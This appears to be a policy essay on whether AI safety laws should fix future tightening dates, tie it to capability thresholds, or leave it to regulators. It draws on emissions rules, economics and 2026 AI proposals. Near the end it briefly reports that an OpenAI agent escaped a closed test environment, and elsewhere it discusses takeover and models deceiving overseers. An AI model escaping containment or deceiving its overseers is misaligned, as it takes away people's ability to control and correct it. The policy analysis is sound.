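# Should AI safety standards commit in advance to scheduled future tightening?

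## What scheduled tightening is, and what the alternatives are

Scheduled tightening means writing a regulation so that its requirements grow stricter on dates announced at the start. The best-known examples come from US environmental law, where some limits went beyond anything manufacturers could achieve when Congress passed them. Lawmakers writing AI safety laws can now commit to stricter requirements on set dates, tie them to measurements of what AI systems can do, or leave each step to whoever is in charge at the time.

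Car exhaust limits are a simple example of scheduled tightening. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) finalized its "Tier 3" standards in March 2014, manufacturers could see what limits their cars would have to meet in 2025. In *Tier 3 Motor Vehicle Emission and Fuel Standards* (2014), the Congressional Research Service expected the standards to cut the main smog-forming exhaust gases by about 80% by model year 2025. On the rule's supplementary driving test, a manufacturer's new cars could emit an average of 103 milligrams of those gases per mile in 2017. DieselNet, a reference site on engine emission rules, shows that limit dropping by six or seven milligrams each year, to 50 in 2025.

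An AI law could require a developer to bring in outside security auditors once one of its models can break into a corporate network unaided. The developer would know what it will have to do but not when, because the timing depends on how fast the models improve, who runs the test and how hard they try.

### The parts of a tightening rule

Both rules need a quantity to measure and an agreed way of measuring it. The historian of technology Johnson (2016) describes the car limits in *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry* as "performance standards", which set a criterion and a test protocol but leave the design to the firm. Both rules also need a required level. Stringency is how demanding that level is, so a limit of 50 milligrams per mile is more stringent than one of 103.

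A date, a measurement or a decision can trigger the tightening, and a law can combine these triggers. The imaginary audit rule might take effect when a model passes the hacking test or on 1 January 2030, whichever comes first. The 2030 date would then be a backstop date, meaning that the requirement applies from that date even if the other trigger has not been met.

A safety valve is a clause that lets a regulator delay or soften a requirement when stated conditions hold, such as when no firm has managed to comply. Emergency powers instead let the government add restrictions quickly. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would let senior federal officials halt a dangerous AI project at once. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

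The size of the penalty matters because a developer can treat a fine smaller than the profit from an early product launch as a business expense. Anthropic (2026), the company behind the Claude models, proposed in its *Advanced AI Framework* that fines rise with repeated violations and with a developer's worldwide revenue.

Finally, the procedure for changing the rule determines how reliable a promised date is. An agency can reopen its own schedule by publishing a new proposal. The EPA did this on 18 May 2026 for Tier 4, the successor to Tier 3, in *Revision of Tier 4 Criteria Pollutant Standards, Part 1* (2026). Congress must pass another statute to undo a schedule it wrote into law. In either case, delaying, weakening or repealing a requirement already announced is a rollback.

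### Forcing technology, or requiring the best that exists

A technology-forcing standard is a legal requirement that available technology cannot yet meet, set so that firms will develop technology that can. The usual example is the 1970 Clean Air Act, and Johnson stresses that Congress specified the emission limits but not the devices. In *Union Electric v. EPA* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court treated a three-year deadline as "central to the regulatory scheme of technology forcing". The summary in the Environmental Law Reporter's *Union Elec. Co. v. EPA* (1976) adds that the regulator sets such a standard without first working out what is affordable or technically possible. The limit is based on public health, and firms are responsible for finding a way to meet it.

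The more cautious alternative is to require the best technology already available, within some limit on cost. People then argue about what those terms mean. Resources' *Environmental Rule Making in Action* points out that people disagree about when a new technology counts as commercially proven, and that equipment suited to a large modern plant may be wrong for a small old one.

Neither approach is the same as scheduled tightening. A legislature can force new technology with a single large step, and it can also write a ten-year schedule that requires only what the better firms already do. ARI's blueprint for AI falls between the two approaches. The regulator would draw on proven practice without treating it as a ceiling, and a developer that demonstrated stronger safety measures could prompt stricter requirements in the next round. This seems sensible, but it creates what economists call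 the ratchet effect, in which firms hold back performance because good results now lead to a harder target later.

### Growing stricter versus starting later

Scheduled tightening is easy to confuse with phased entry into force, in which a requirement takes effect later but does not get stricter. Tier 3 contains both. The allowed average for smog-forming gases falls every year, which is tightening. The rule also limits soot to 3 milligrams per mile on the standard driving test (federal code, eCFR). Manufacturers had to meet that limit on a growing share of their sales over five years, but the limit did not change.

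The regulatory term "phase-in" does not distinguish between the two cases. ICCT's *Tier 3 Motor Vehicle Emission and Fuel Standards (Final Rule)* (2014) uses it for the falling averages, and DieselNet uses it for soot.

Dates in AI policy are often for phased entry. For example, Anthropic's framework would give developers six months after a law's enactment to engage an independent evaluator, but that clause doesn't make the evaluation more demanding in year three. Meeting such a deadline shows that developers can organize themselves in time for a known duty, but it isn't evidence that they would invent something new to meet a harder one.

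### What an AI safety standard can demand

AI safety laws mostly target frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, though the exact definition depends on the law. The laws usually identify these companies by training compute, the total arithmetic used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a law regulates a model. Anthropic proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, combined with either $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly research spending. ARI proposed 10²⁶ FLOP, combined with $100 million in yearly training costs.

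Proposals differ on what the law should then require of these companies. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive set out five principles for legislation, ranging from risk assessments to limits on the pace of development, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggested that developers might have to devote at least 70% of their computing power to serving customers and 25% to safety research whose results they publish. The table sorts the main kinds of requirement by what a schedule could make stricter. Some details of Amodei's plan come from *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

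| Demand | Example from 2026 | Source | What a schedule could tighten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Public risk report every six months | Anthropic | Frequency |
| Testing | Mandatory tests by government or licensed bodies | Stanton | Number and depth of tests; no common unit |
| Information security | Regular trial break-ins, covering outsiders and insiders | Anthropic | Frequency; skill of the attacker to withstand |
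| Safeguards | Mitigations once a model shows a named behavior or test result | ARI | No common scale |
| Outside audit | Evaluator sees unredacted reports and the best models | Anthropic | Depth of access; graded levels of assurance |
| Limits on use | No AI research with models less than nine months old | Lifland and colleagues | Months; shares of computing power |

A legislature could already schedule changes to requirements stated as frequencies, months or shares of computing power. But these numbers measure activity, and a developer could publish twelve risk reports a year instead of two without making any model safer. Rules about activity therefore encourage gaming, which means meeting a rule's measured requirement without achieving its purpose.

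Audits offer a slightly better basis for scheduled tightening. *The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, cites a framework by Brundage and colleagues that defines levels of assurance for AI audits. The levels are ranked, but nobody can say that the steps between them are equal. A law could still require level two in 2028 and level three in 2030, provided that the definitions didn't change, but legislators couldn't tell from the ranks how hard the next step would be.

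### The problem of units

The EPA could write the last line of its table eleven years ahead because a milligram would be the same in 2025 as in 2014, and nobody had to argue in 2025 about what the line meant. Most of the properties people want from a safe AI model have no such unit. For example, there is no agreed definition of what it means for one model to be half as likely as another to deceive its overseers, so a law can't set that as a requirement for 2030.

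A legislature could instead require developers to show "stronger evidence of safety" from 2030. This would fix the date of the tightening but leave someone in 2030 to decide what counts as stronger.

Such evidence would naturally go in a safety case, a developer's argument that its model will not cause harm or escape human control. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that anyone can yet write a good standard for safety cases. He thinks nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so auditors would fall back on unprincipled judgments. Industry proposals show this gap too. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for federal law gave far more detail on overriding state laws than on measuring risk or defining thresholds.

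Harm can be measured in units such as dollars or deaths. A draft bill from Anthropic, described in TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. These harms are easy to count after they happen, but somebody has to predict them before a model is released.

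One could also regulate the probability of disaster directly. Lifland and colleagues suggest a cap of 1% existential risk per company per month, with outside assessors estimating the risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Gan (2026), examines a law that combines a cap of roughly this size with a limit on delay. In Gan's scenario, AI development takes 18 months at full speed and the regulator will tolerate 12 months of delay, so the developer has 30 months in all. Without safeguards, the final model would pose about 57 times the permitted monthly risk, so safety research has to halve the risk about 5.8 times. If each halving takes 2.9 months with all of the developer's computing power devoted to it, the research takes at least 17.2 months.

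That fits into 30 months with some slack. But 17.2 is 57% of 30, so if safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, no policy can meet both the risk level and the date. Gan took his inputs from the AI Futures Project's judgments, because nobody has measured how much safety research reduces risk. A legislator who picked a risk level and a date today would not know whether both could be met. Engineers in the 1970s didn't know whether they could meet their limits either, but they could test a prototype and measure how far it fell short.

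### What regulators can measure instead

Training compute does have a unit, and at least one AI proposal schedules changes to a limit on it. *Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation*, another forum essay, proposes that a regulator raise a cap on the size of training runs every 1 January, test the new models from July, and approve the safe ones on 31 December. If none passed, the next increase would be delayed. This schedule relaxes a limit, whereas Tier 3 tightens one, but both depend on having a unit. Asked about progress from better algorithms, the author replied that the scheme would work less well there because such progress lacks "the cardinal structure of compute size".

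That is a serious gap, because better algorithms let developers get the same capability from fewer operations. A compute threshold that catches every dangerous model this year may miss some in later years. For this reason, ARI and Anthropic both want regular reviews of their thresholds and expect that a definition based on capability may eventually be needed.

A capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do, such as finding flaws in software or helping to design a pathogen. It should measure what someone could get out of the model with reasonable effort, which can be much more than an ordinary user sees. A model that refuses to write malware because of a filter that is easy to remove still has the ability. A capability threshold is a measured level of ability at which stricter requirements begin to apply.

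A single test covers a narrow set of skills, so some proposals use a composite score. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks (standardized tests for AI models) into one score. Lifland and colleagues suggest that the government could use such an index to track the most advanced models and adjust its requirements, preferably including some private tests to make it harder for developers to train for the score.

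Compute and the ECI give some indication of how powerful a model is, but very little of how safe it is. They can help lawmakers decide when a duty should begin, but better capability scores will not solve the separate problem of how demanding that duty should be.

### Three positions and what divides them

Scheduled tightening means writing a series of increasingly strict requirements into the rule at the start, each with the date it takes effect. One alternative is capability thresholds, where stricter requirements begin when AI reaches a measured level of ability. Another is discretionary review, where a regulator or legislature decides later whether to tighten.

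Discretionary review can be planned or ad hoc. ARI's blueprint would require the regulator to reset its minimum standards on a fixed cycle and forbid it to accept a lower margin of safety than before. Firms would know when each review is due but not what it will require. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes starting with broad principles under close supervision and writing more specific rules as regulators learn. In June 2026, according to ARI, the Trump administration effectively restricted the deployment of one group of Anthropic models and asked OpenAI to hold back another group of models, with neither step based on a statutory standard for adequate safety practices.

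*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a cap on how fast a firm may scale up a risky technology. The cap moves as time passes and information arrives. Scaling up is irreversible, and the firm may know more than the regulator. In this model, the moving cap gives the best worst-case result, and it is the only such rule that the regulator would still want to keep at every later date, so the regulator doesn't need to commit to it in advance. But the regulator in the model always wants what is good for society, and much of the appeal of a fixed schedule comes from the fear that real regulators will give in to pressure from the firms they regulate.

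The disagreement is largely about factual questions, such as whether announced limits led to new technology or only reflected what was coming anyway, whether they survived lobbying by the affected firms, and how much firms gamed them. For capability thresholds, the main uncertainty is whether anyone can measure AI ability accurately and early enough to trigger a legal duty, when a developer may have good reason to want a low score. For discretionary review, it is whether the people with the power to tighten standards use it in time. AI also has a short record of its own, because legislators and companies have already announced dates and thresholds, and it matters a good deal whether they kept them.

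## The case for a fixed schedule

Supporters of fixed schedules argue that developers need time for research. A developer that knows in 2026 what the law will require in 2030 can work backwards from that date, hire people and try an approach that might fail. If a regulator gives only six months' notice, it can require only what somebody has already built.

AI developers already plan years ahead. Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that Anthropic buys most of its computing power under multi-year commitments, made well before it uses the chips. A developer that knew a limit on research computing was coming could allow for it when signing such contracts. A limit announced at short notice might leave the developer with chips it could no longer use as planned.

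A fixed date for tighter standards also creates customers for outside companies that make monitoring software or test models for hidden flaws. Start-ups in this business have trouble raising money if nobody has to buy their products. Heim and Koessler observed in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that there was no mature industry of outside firms able to check what models can do. If a law required basic audits in 2028 and deeper ones in 2030, prospective auditors would know roughly how many people to train. They would also have a financial reason to defend the schedule when developers asked for a delay.

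A fixed schedule can also be fairer to competitors. Safety research uses money and chips that a developer could spend on products, so a developer that does more of it than its rivals risks falling behind. It will do this research more readily if everyone faces the same requirement on the same day. Case-by-case decisions make equal treatment less certain. Westover worries that auditors and regulators judging safety cases might treat companies differently for reasons unrelated to safety. A common date still favors the developer closest to complying, but that advantage comes from the developer's own work.

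Supporters also want tightening to be the default. Under discretionary review, the old standard stays in place if the agency is distracted, short of staff or divided. With a schedule, the stricter standard takes effect even then, unless somebody gathers the votes to stop it.

### Why a well-meaning regulator might not keep its word

These benefits depend on firms believing the schedule, and economists have a general reason to doubt that they will. The best plan to announce today may no longer be the best plan to carry out later, a problem called time inconsistency. People who foresee this won't act on the announcement.

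Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, gave the example of houses on a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody built there, so it announces that it won't pay for dams. But once the houses exist, protecting them is worth the money, so the government builds the dams. People who expect this build there anyway, and the government pays for dams it never wanted.

Bad policy can arise even without greedy rulers or citizens who want different things. As Stokey (2003) pointed out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, the surprise was that the problem arises even in a society of identical households. Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* traces it to the fact that people change their behavior according to what they expect the government to do. Limiting the government's discretion can therefore give better results, even if the government means well.

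Regulators might relax the law even if they don't give in to lobbying. Suppose that in 2030 no developer has the safety technology the law requires. Enforcing the law would take useful products off the market, so an honest regulator might reasonably decide to relax it, and developers can foresee this in 2026.

Gersbach and Glazer (1999), in *Markets and regulatory hold-up problems*, applied this reasoning to environmental rules. Many such rules only work if firms first make irreversible investments that lower the cost of compliance. A firm may therefore choose not to invest, which keeps compliance expensive and forces the regulator to drop the rule, a problem known as regulatory hold-up. Gersbach and Glazer showed that an emissions tax may not solve this problem if it is the government's only tool. Tradeable permits can solve it, because they allow an outcome in which every firm invests and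 the government imposes the rule.

Hold-up doesn't affect every kind of regulation. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the regulator would still want to keep the moving cap later. But the firm in their model learns by scaling up and by waiting, and doesn't have to pay for research years before a deadline that the regulator might drop.

### A worked example

Suppose two developers face a strict limit in 2030. A developer that spends $100 million on research can meet the limit at no further cost. A developer that skips the research must spend $150 million on clumsier measures if the limit holds, and nothing if the regulator backs down.

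Research saves the developer 150 if the limit holds. Since the research costs 100, it is worth paying for only if the developer thinks the limit has more than a two-thirds chance of holding.

Suppose the limit has a 0.3 chance of surviving if neither developer invests. If at least one does, the chance rises to 0.9, because the regulator can point to a company that has complied. The table shows the choice each developer faces.

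| | If the other developer does not invest | If the other developer invests |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the limit holds if this developer skips research | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Expected cost of skipping research | 45 | 135 |
| Cost of doing research | 100 | 100 |

Each developer will invest if it expects the other to invest, and do nothing if it expects the other to do nothing, so either outcome sustains itself. The limit probably holds if both invest, but the regulator will probably back down if neither does.

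A developer that invests alone raises the chance of enforcement to 0.9, but it gains nothing from this because it pays 100 whether or not the standard is enforced. Its rival's expected cost rises from 45 to 135.

A credible commitment removes the bad outcome. If the law made the chance of enforcement 0.9 whatever the developers did, skipping research would cost 135 and both would invest. A chance of 0.7 would also be enough. But raising the chance from 0.3 to 0.6 would achieve nothing in this example, because skipping research would still cost only 90. Real firms have different costs, so some would respond to the weaker commitment.

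The example also shows how permits can help. Suppose a developer that has done the research can sell a spare permit for 120 if the limit holds. Investing alone then costs 100 but brings in an expected 108 from the sale, which is better than doing nothing at a cost of 45. The other developer can expect to pay 108 for a permit, so it prefers to spend 100 on research. Both invest, so neither needs to trade. It is less clear what an AI safety permit would be, though companies might trade shares of a fixed amount of research computing.

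Commitment alone doesn't make research worthwhile if it is unlikely to succeed. Even when the limit is certain to be enforced, the chance of success must be above two thirds. A legislature could change this by banning models that miss the limit. If skipping research then cost 500 instead of 150, a 25% chance of success would be enough, given the 0.9 chance of enforcement. But a harsher consequence also makes it more tempting to relent when the date arrives.

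### A compute threshold that falls by formula

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) considered a compute threshold of, for example, 10²⁶ FLOP, and suggested that it could fall by formula to keep up with better algorithms. A regulator can apply such a threshold before training starts, and developers who can afford that much computation can usually afford to comply.

If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, a threshold scheduled to halve at the same rate would drop from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP in a little over three years, without anyone having to amend the law.

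This differs from a fixed schedule in two ways. The suggested formula would follow new models' scores on standard benchmarks, so developers would know the method in advance but not the numbers. A falling threshold also brings more models under the rule without making the duties stricter.

Heim and Koessler later distinguished fixed thresholds, which regulators revise from time to time, from dynamic ones, which move by rule. The EU's AI Act and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, both used fixed thresholds and left revisions to officials. A dynamic threshold might be set at one tenth of the computation used for the largest model so far. That threshold would rise as models grew, so a rule that moves a threshold doesn't necessarily tighten the standard.

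Heim and Koessler thought that regulators should be able to override even a dynamic threshold, partly because it isn't obvious whether the threshold should rise or fall. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, but a much lower threshold would catch start-ups and university researchers. It could rise if society gets better at defending itself or if regulators learn which models are harmless. They saw the pace of algorithmic progress as only an upper limit on how fast the threshold might have to fall. The EPA didn't face this difficulty with car exhaust, where a stricter limit clearly meant a lower number.

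### Limits that do not wait for evidence

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project argued for limiting the resources that go into AI research without waiting for signs of danger. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, distinguished two forms of "pacing", by which he means delaying when AI reaches a given level of capability. Unconditional pacing applies a constant limit throughout, such as a rule that AI research and development may use no more than 10% of a company's computing power. Conditional pacing applies only under certain conditions, such as a high estimate of risk or a crossed capability threshold, so it might bind one company but not its rival, or the same company one week but not the next.

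Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, proposed a cap of this kind. Their sample company uses 64% of its computing power for research that improves capabilities and 19% for serving customers. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capability research, starting in January 2027, would delay by a year the "intelligence explosion," a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. They don't think a year is likely to be enough to prevent AI from taking over, and they want governments to use that time to set up something more durable. They also say they published quickly and aren't very confident in any one detail.

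The group's modeling suggests that other limits would do much less. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help with AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two months. Anthropic's six-week delay to one training run would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues during the delay and developers can use the improved algorithms as soon as training resumes. All these figures come from the group's own forecasting model and are very uncertain.

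A constant 15% cap is unconditional, but it does not tighten over time. The amount of research it allows grows with the company's computing power. If that power doubled every six months, 15% of it after one year would equal 60% of what the company started with.

Two of Westover's suggested stopgaps would tighten over time. One caps spending on research computing at 10% of the company's total computing budget as of the end of 2026. If that budget doubled every six months, the cap would equal 2.5% of the total after a year and about 0.6% after two. The other bans models made after January 2026 from AI research, so the permitted models would fall further behind the best ones every month. His alternative, a six-month lag, would keep that gap at six months.

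Westover gives several reasons for not waiting until a model looks dangerous. He compares conditional pacing to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, with brakes that might work less well than expected. Thieves could also steal a dangerous model, or the methods for building it, from a company that never intended to release it. And a company that has to stop when it finds a danger has less reason to run the tests that would reveal one.

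His point about promises is close to Kydland and Prescott's. A company's promise to stop once the situation becomes dangerous is hard to believe, but slowing down now is a visible sacrifice that shows the company is serious. A pause with no set date might also surprise other countries and leave too little time to negotiate.

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argues in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that getting a company to promise a conditional pause is not necessarily easier than getting it to pause. A conditional promise requires the company to act later on ambiguous evidence about the situation and about what its rivals will do, which companies tend not to do. His observation is about how companies behave when pauses are voluntary, but a regulator enforcing a conditional law would face similar evidence, and the companies would dispute it.

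Irving does accept some conditions. He defends one plan in which a company pauses training first and resumes if the others don't follow. The company uses evidence to decide when to end the pause, but it doesn't need to recognize the right moment to start.

The AI Futures Project also allows for conditions later. In August, Lifland and colleagues described their monthly cap on risk as their best guess at the ideal system. Westover doesn't want companies to wait for the science of risk assessment to mature before they slow down. That is a good argument for a simple limit in 2027, but a legislature can't use it to work out what the limit should be in 2032.

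Even a simple limit needs enforcement. Lifland wants companies to report how they use their computing power and outside auditors to verify the reports. The auditors would also have to check that companies have no hidden chips, and distinguish capability research from safety research. Larsen and Dean admit they have no crisp definition, and propose counting any work that improves capabilities at all as capability research, even if it also improves safety.

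### What it costs to commit early

One objection to committing early is that the regulator must choose a rule before anyone knows how well safety research will work. Gan used a model of a single AI lab to estimate how much that ignorance worsens the outcome. At full speed, the lab devotes 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers.

The model uses the same 18-month scenario as Gan's companion paper. The scenario starts when AI can automate coding and ends when AI outperforms top experts. In it, computing power doubles every six months, and the chance of losing control of AI is 75% if the lab changes nothing.

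Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, that reduces all later risk. The risk of catastrophe per month is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

Here F is the level of capability. The first term, h(F), is the danger of operating models at that level, and the second is the danger of moving to a higher level. Raising S by about 0.69 halves the risk. Half of the baseline learning happens without any computing power set aside for safety, and the rest grows with the square root of the share set aside. Doubling that share from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

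The regulator wants the lowest possible chance of catastrophe, within two limits. No capability milestone may arrive more than 12 months late, and customers may lose only a certain amount of service. In the main case, they lose 11.5% of the service they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months' worth.

To test commitment, Gan considered 13 versions of the safety technology. In some, safety research is less productive than expected or its lessons carry over poorly to stronger models. In three, safety work also advances capability. The regulator has to choose one fixed division of computing power that meets both limits in all 13 versions. Gan searched 11,804 such divisions for the one with the smallest worst-case regret. Regret is the extra chance of catastrophe compared with the best fixed division for a regulator who already knew the technology.

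In the ten versions where safety work doesn't advance capability, the committed rule was never more than 0.28 percentage points worse than the rule chosen with knowledge of the technology. The regulator in these versions knows in advance how much delay and lost service each rule will cause, and the ranking of the rules that keep both acceptably low hardly changes with the technology.

When safety work also advances capability, the loss from the regulator's ignorance rises to as much as 5.9 points in the main case. The lab reaches its milestones sooner than the regulator expected and customers lose less, so an informed regulator would have required more safety research. This is a practical problem because safety and capability research are often hard to tell apart.

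The committed rule can have zero regret and still leave a high risk of catastrophe. If safety research is only a quarter as productive as in the baseline, the chance of catastrophe is 96.75% under the rule, compared with 97.92% at full speed. The rule's regret is zero here because no other feasible fixed division on the grid does better.

The test also doesn't show what a regulator could gain by changing its rule as evidence came in, because both the committed regulator and the informed one must keep the same shares throughout. The lab has no aims of its own and simply obeys, so it can't refuse to invest in the hope that the regulator will relent. The model therefore quantifies the downside of committing without testing the main benefit that Gersbach and Glazer would expect.

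Gan's other assumptions are strong too: the regulator can observe and enforce the division of computing power, the total supply of chips doesn't respond to the rule, and the model accounts for rivals only through the 12-month limit on delay. The formulas for risk are also assumptions.

In the model, shifting computing power to safety is fairly clearly more effective when done early. If customers give up the computing power, a constant safety share of 14.8% lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 57.7%. For the same loss of service, devoting 25.8% to safety until capability has covered 30% of the distance, and then returning to 5%, lowers it to 52.1%. An early shift works better because the knowledge gained protects against everything that comes afterwards, and because customers lose less while the lab has fewer chips and weaker models. Gan's companion paper also found that early shifts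 towards safety research reduced risk most consistently across ten versions of the technology.

In the model, the best schedule is therefore strictest at the start and looser later, the opposite of Tier 3. But Tier 3 limits a car's emissions, while Gan's rules control what a lab puts into research. A developer facing a strict safety standard in 2030 would also want to do much of its research early. A law could combine both kinds of rule by requiring labs to devote a large share of their computing power to safety research in the first years and to provide stronger evidence of safety later, if legislators could define that evidence.

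## The case for tightening when AI reaches a measured capability

If a standard uses a capability threshold instead of a date, its stricter requirements begin when a model reaches the threshold, whether that happens in 2027 or 2040.

The main reason to tie tightening to measured capability is that danger depends on what a model can do. A model too weak to help anyone make a pathogen will still be about as weak in 2030, while one that can help is dangerous from the day its developer finishes training it. Gan's formula for monthly risk, for example, includes capability but not the year. A scheduled date can substitute for a capability measurement only if someone has correctly predicted AI progress.

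A threshold also costs developers little while their models remain below it. They pay for the tests, but they don't have to hire auditors or set aside chips for a danger that may be ten years away. If progress stalled at today's level, a requirement scheduled for 2030 would still take effect, while one tied to a higher score would not.

People with very different expectations can therefore agree on the rule. Suppose one senator thinks AI will be able to build its own successor without human help in 2028, and another doesn't expect this before 2045. They won't agree on a date, but both could vote for a rule that takes effect when a model passes a test of that ability. The second senator expects the rule to impose almost no burden for nearly twenty years. That agreement may not last, though. A senator who voted for the rule because it seemed remote has a strong reason to reopen it once a model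 comes close to passing, so the problem of time inconsistency applies to thresholds too.

Agreeing early matters because lawmaking is slow. A commentary on the AI Futures Project's blog estimates that an enforceable US rule would take four to six years from the start of the process, even if political support never wavers. Congress has to pass the statute, somebody has to fund and staff an agency, and the agency then needs one or two years to consult on its rules. If Congress waited until a model looked dangerous, developers would make years of further progress before anyone could enforce a rule.

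### From voluntary promises to proposals for law

Holden Karnofsky described the general form of such a commitment in a 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. Under it, if a model has a certain dangerous ability, its developer must have certain protections in place or delay the model until it does.

Some companies had already made promises like this. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that Anthropic's 2023 safety policy matched specific abilities to specific safety measures. At a 2024 summit in South Korea, 16 companies promised to set thresholds beyond which they would consider severe risks intolerable without adequate protection. Painter (2025), policy director at METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, describes such policies in *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments"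 for Extreme Security* as a roadmap for keeping security in step with capability.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two capability levels. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with "Critical" capability could open new ones. High-capability models need safeguards before release, and Critical-capability models also need them during development. The *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

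These levels are defined in words, so someone at the company has to decide whether a model fits them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that companies keep discretion at the key decision points and that outsiders have little basis for judging whether their practices are adequate. A law could assign some of those decisions to people outside the company.

### Amodei's outline for legislation

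In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) called for slower capability gains so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In his second essay, published on 30 November, he turned this into an early outline for US law with five principles.

Under the first three, companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as an employee. In *AI*, a newsletter post about the essay, Parekh (2026) likens this arrangement to bank supervision. These duties would apply to frontier models from the start, without a further threshold.

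The fifth principle contains the capability thresholds. Lifland quotes Amodei's proposal to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain thresholds without "corresponding improvements in safety and security". If the next threshold were a score of 190, a developer with a model at 185 would have to show better protections before training or deploying one at 190. It matters that the proposal covers training, because a developer can get a lot of use out of a model that it never sells.

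This fits Amodei's view that a pause in AI development is infeasible and undesirable, because a threshold lets development continue for as long as safety keeps up. He also wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", in a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A federal floor would let a state set a lower threshold than Congress did.

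The comparison is difficult because its safety side has no score. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process for blocking models, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", as Stanton quotes him. Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgments with the current science of risk assessment. He still thinks the government should have the power to block models, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits. But he would rather cap computing power for research than rely on thresholds.

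The fourth principle is a waiting period. After finishing a significantly more capable frontier model, a developer couldn't use it to improve future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei wants to prevent AI systems from building their own successors without human intervention or understanding. He says AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon.

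A new level of capability starts this waiting period, which is then counted in days. A useful side effect is that the wait keeps research further behind the newest model when progress speeds up, without anyone amending the law. If the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rises by 14 points a year, roughly its recent rate, a 90-day wait keeps research about 3.5 points behind. If that rate doubles, the same wait keeps it about seven points behind.

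Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself, and Parekh says the company regards it as an experiment. Its safety and security teams can use the new model during the wait. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept up a 14-day wait throughout the rapid phase of AI progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the full automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. He estimates that the 60 to 90 days in the proposed law would delay the automation of white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The agency's power to extend the wait may therefore matter more than the initial length Congress sets.

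### OpenAI's successive thresholds

On the same day, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which its chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Under their proposal, developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each in a series of capability thresholds.

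Under this proposal, the developer has the burden of proof and has to stop if the evidence is unclear. If a government only has the power to block a dangerous model, the developer can go ahead in an unclear case unless an official acts.

OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A model with a perplexity of ten is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ", according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

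The proposal gives no number for the first threshold. OpenAI says only that the threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. As Constantin notes, the proposal also doesn't say who would check that companies follow the rules or what would happen to one that didn't. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a short comment on the proposal, Downes (2026) reads all this as a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

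That seems too harsh, because losing the ability to monitor a model would be a sensible place to stop. But somebody would have to devise a test for that loss, and a company can't prepare for a threshold that nobody has defined. OpenAI argues that all companies must follow the same rules, or cautious ones will fall behind. Constantin reports that in September one of OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed test environment. OpenAI responded by pausing work on its strongest models, which it says put it at a real disadvantage against competitors. A shared rule that nobody enforces would leave the next cautious company at the same disadvantage.

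### How much risk a threshold allows

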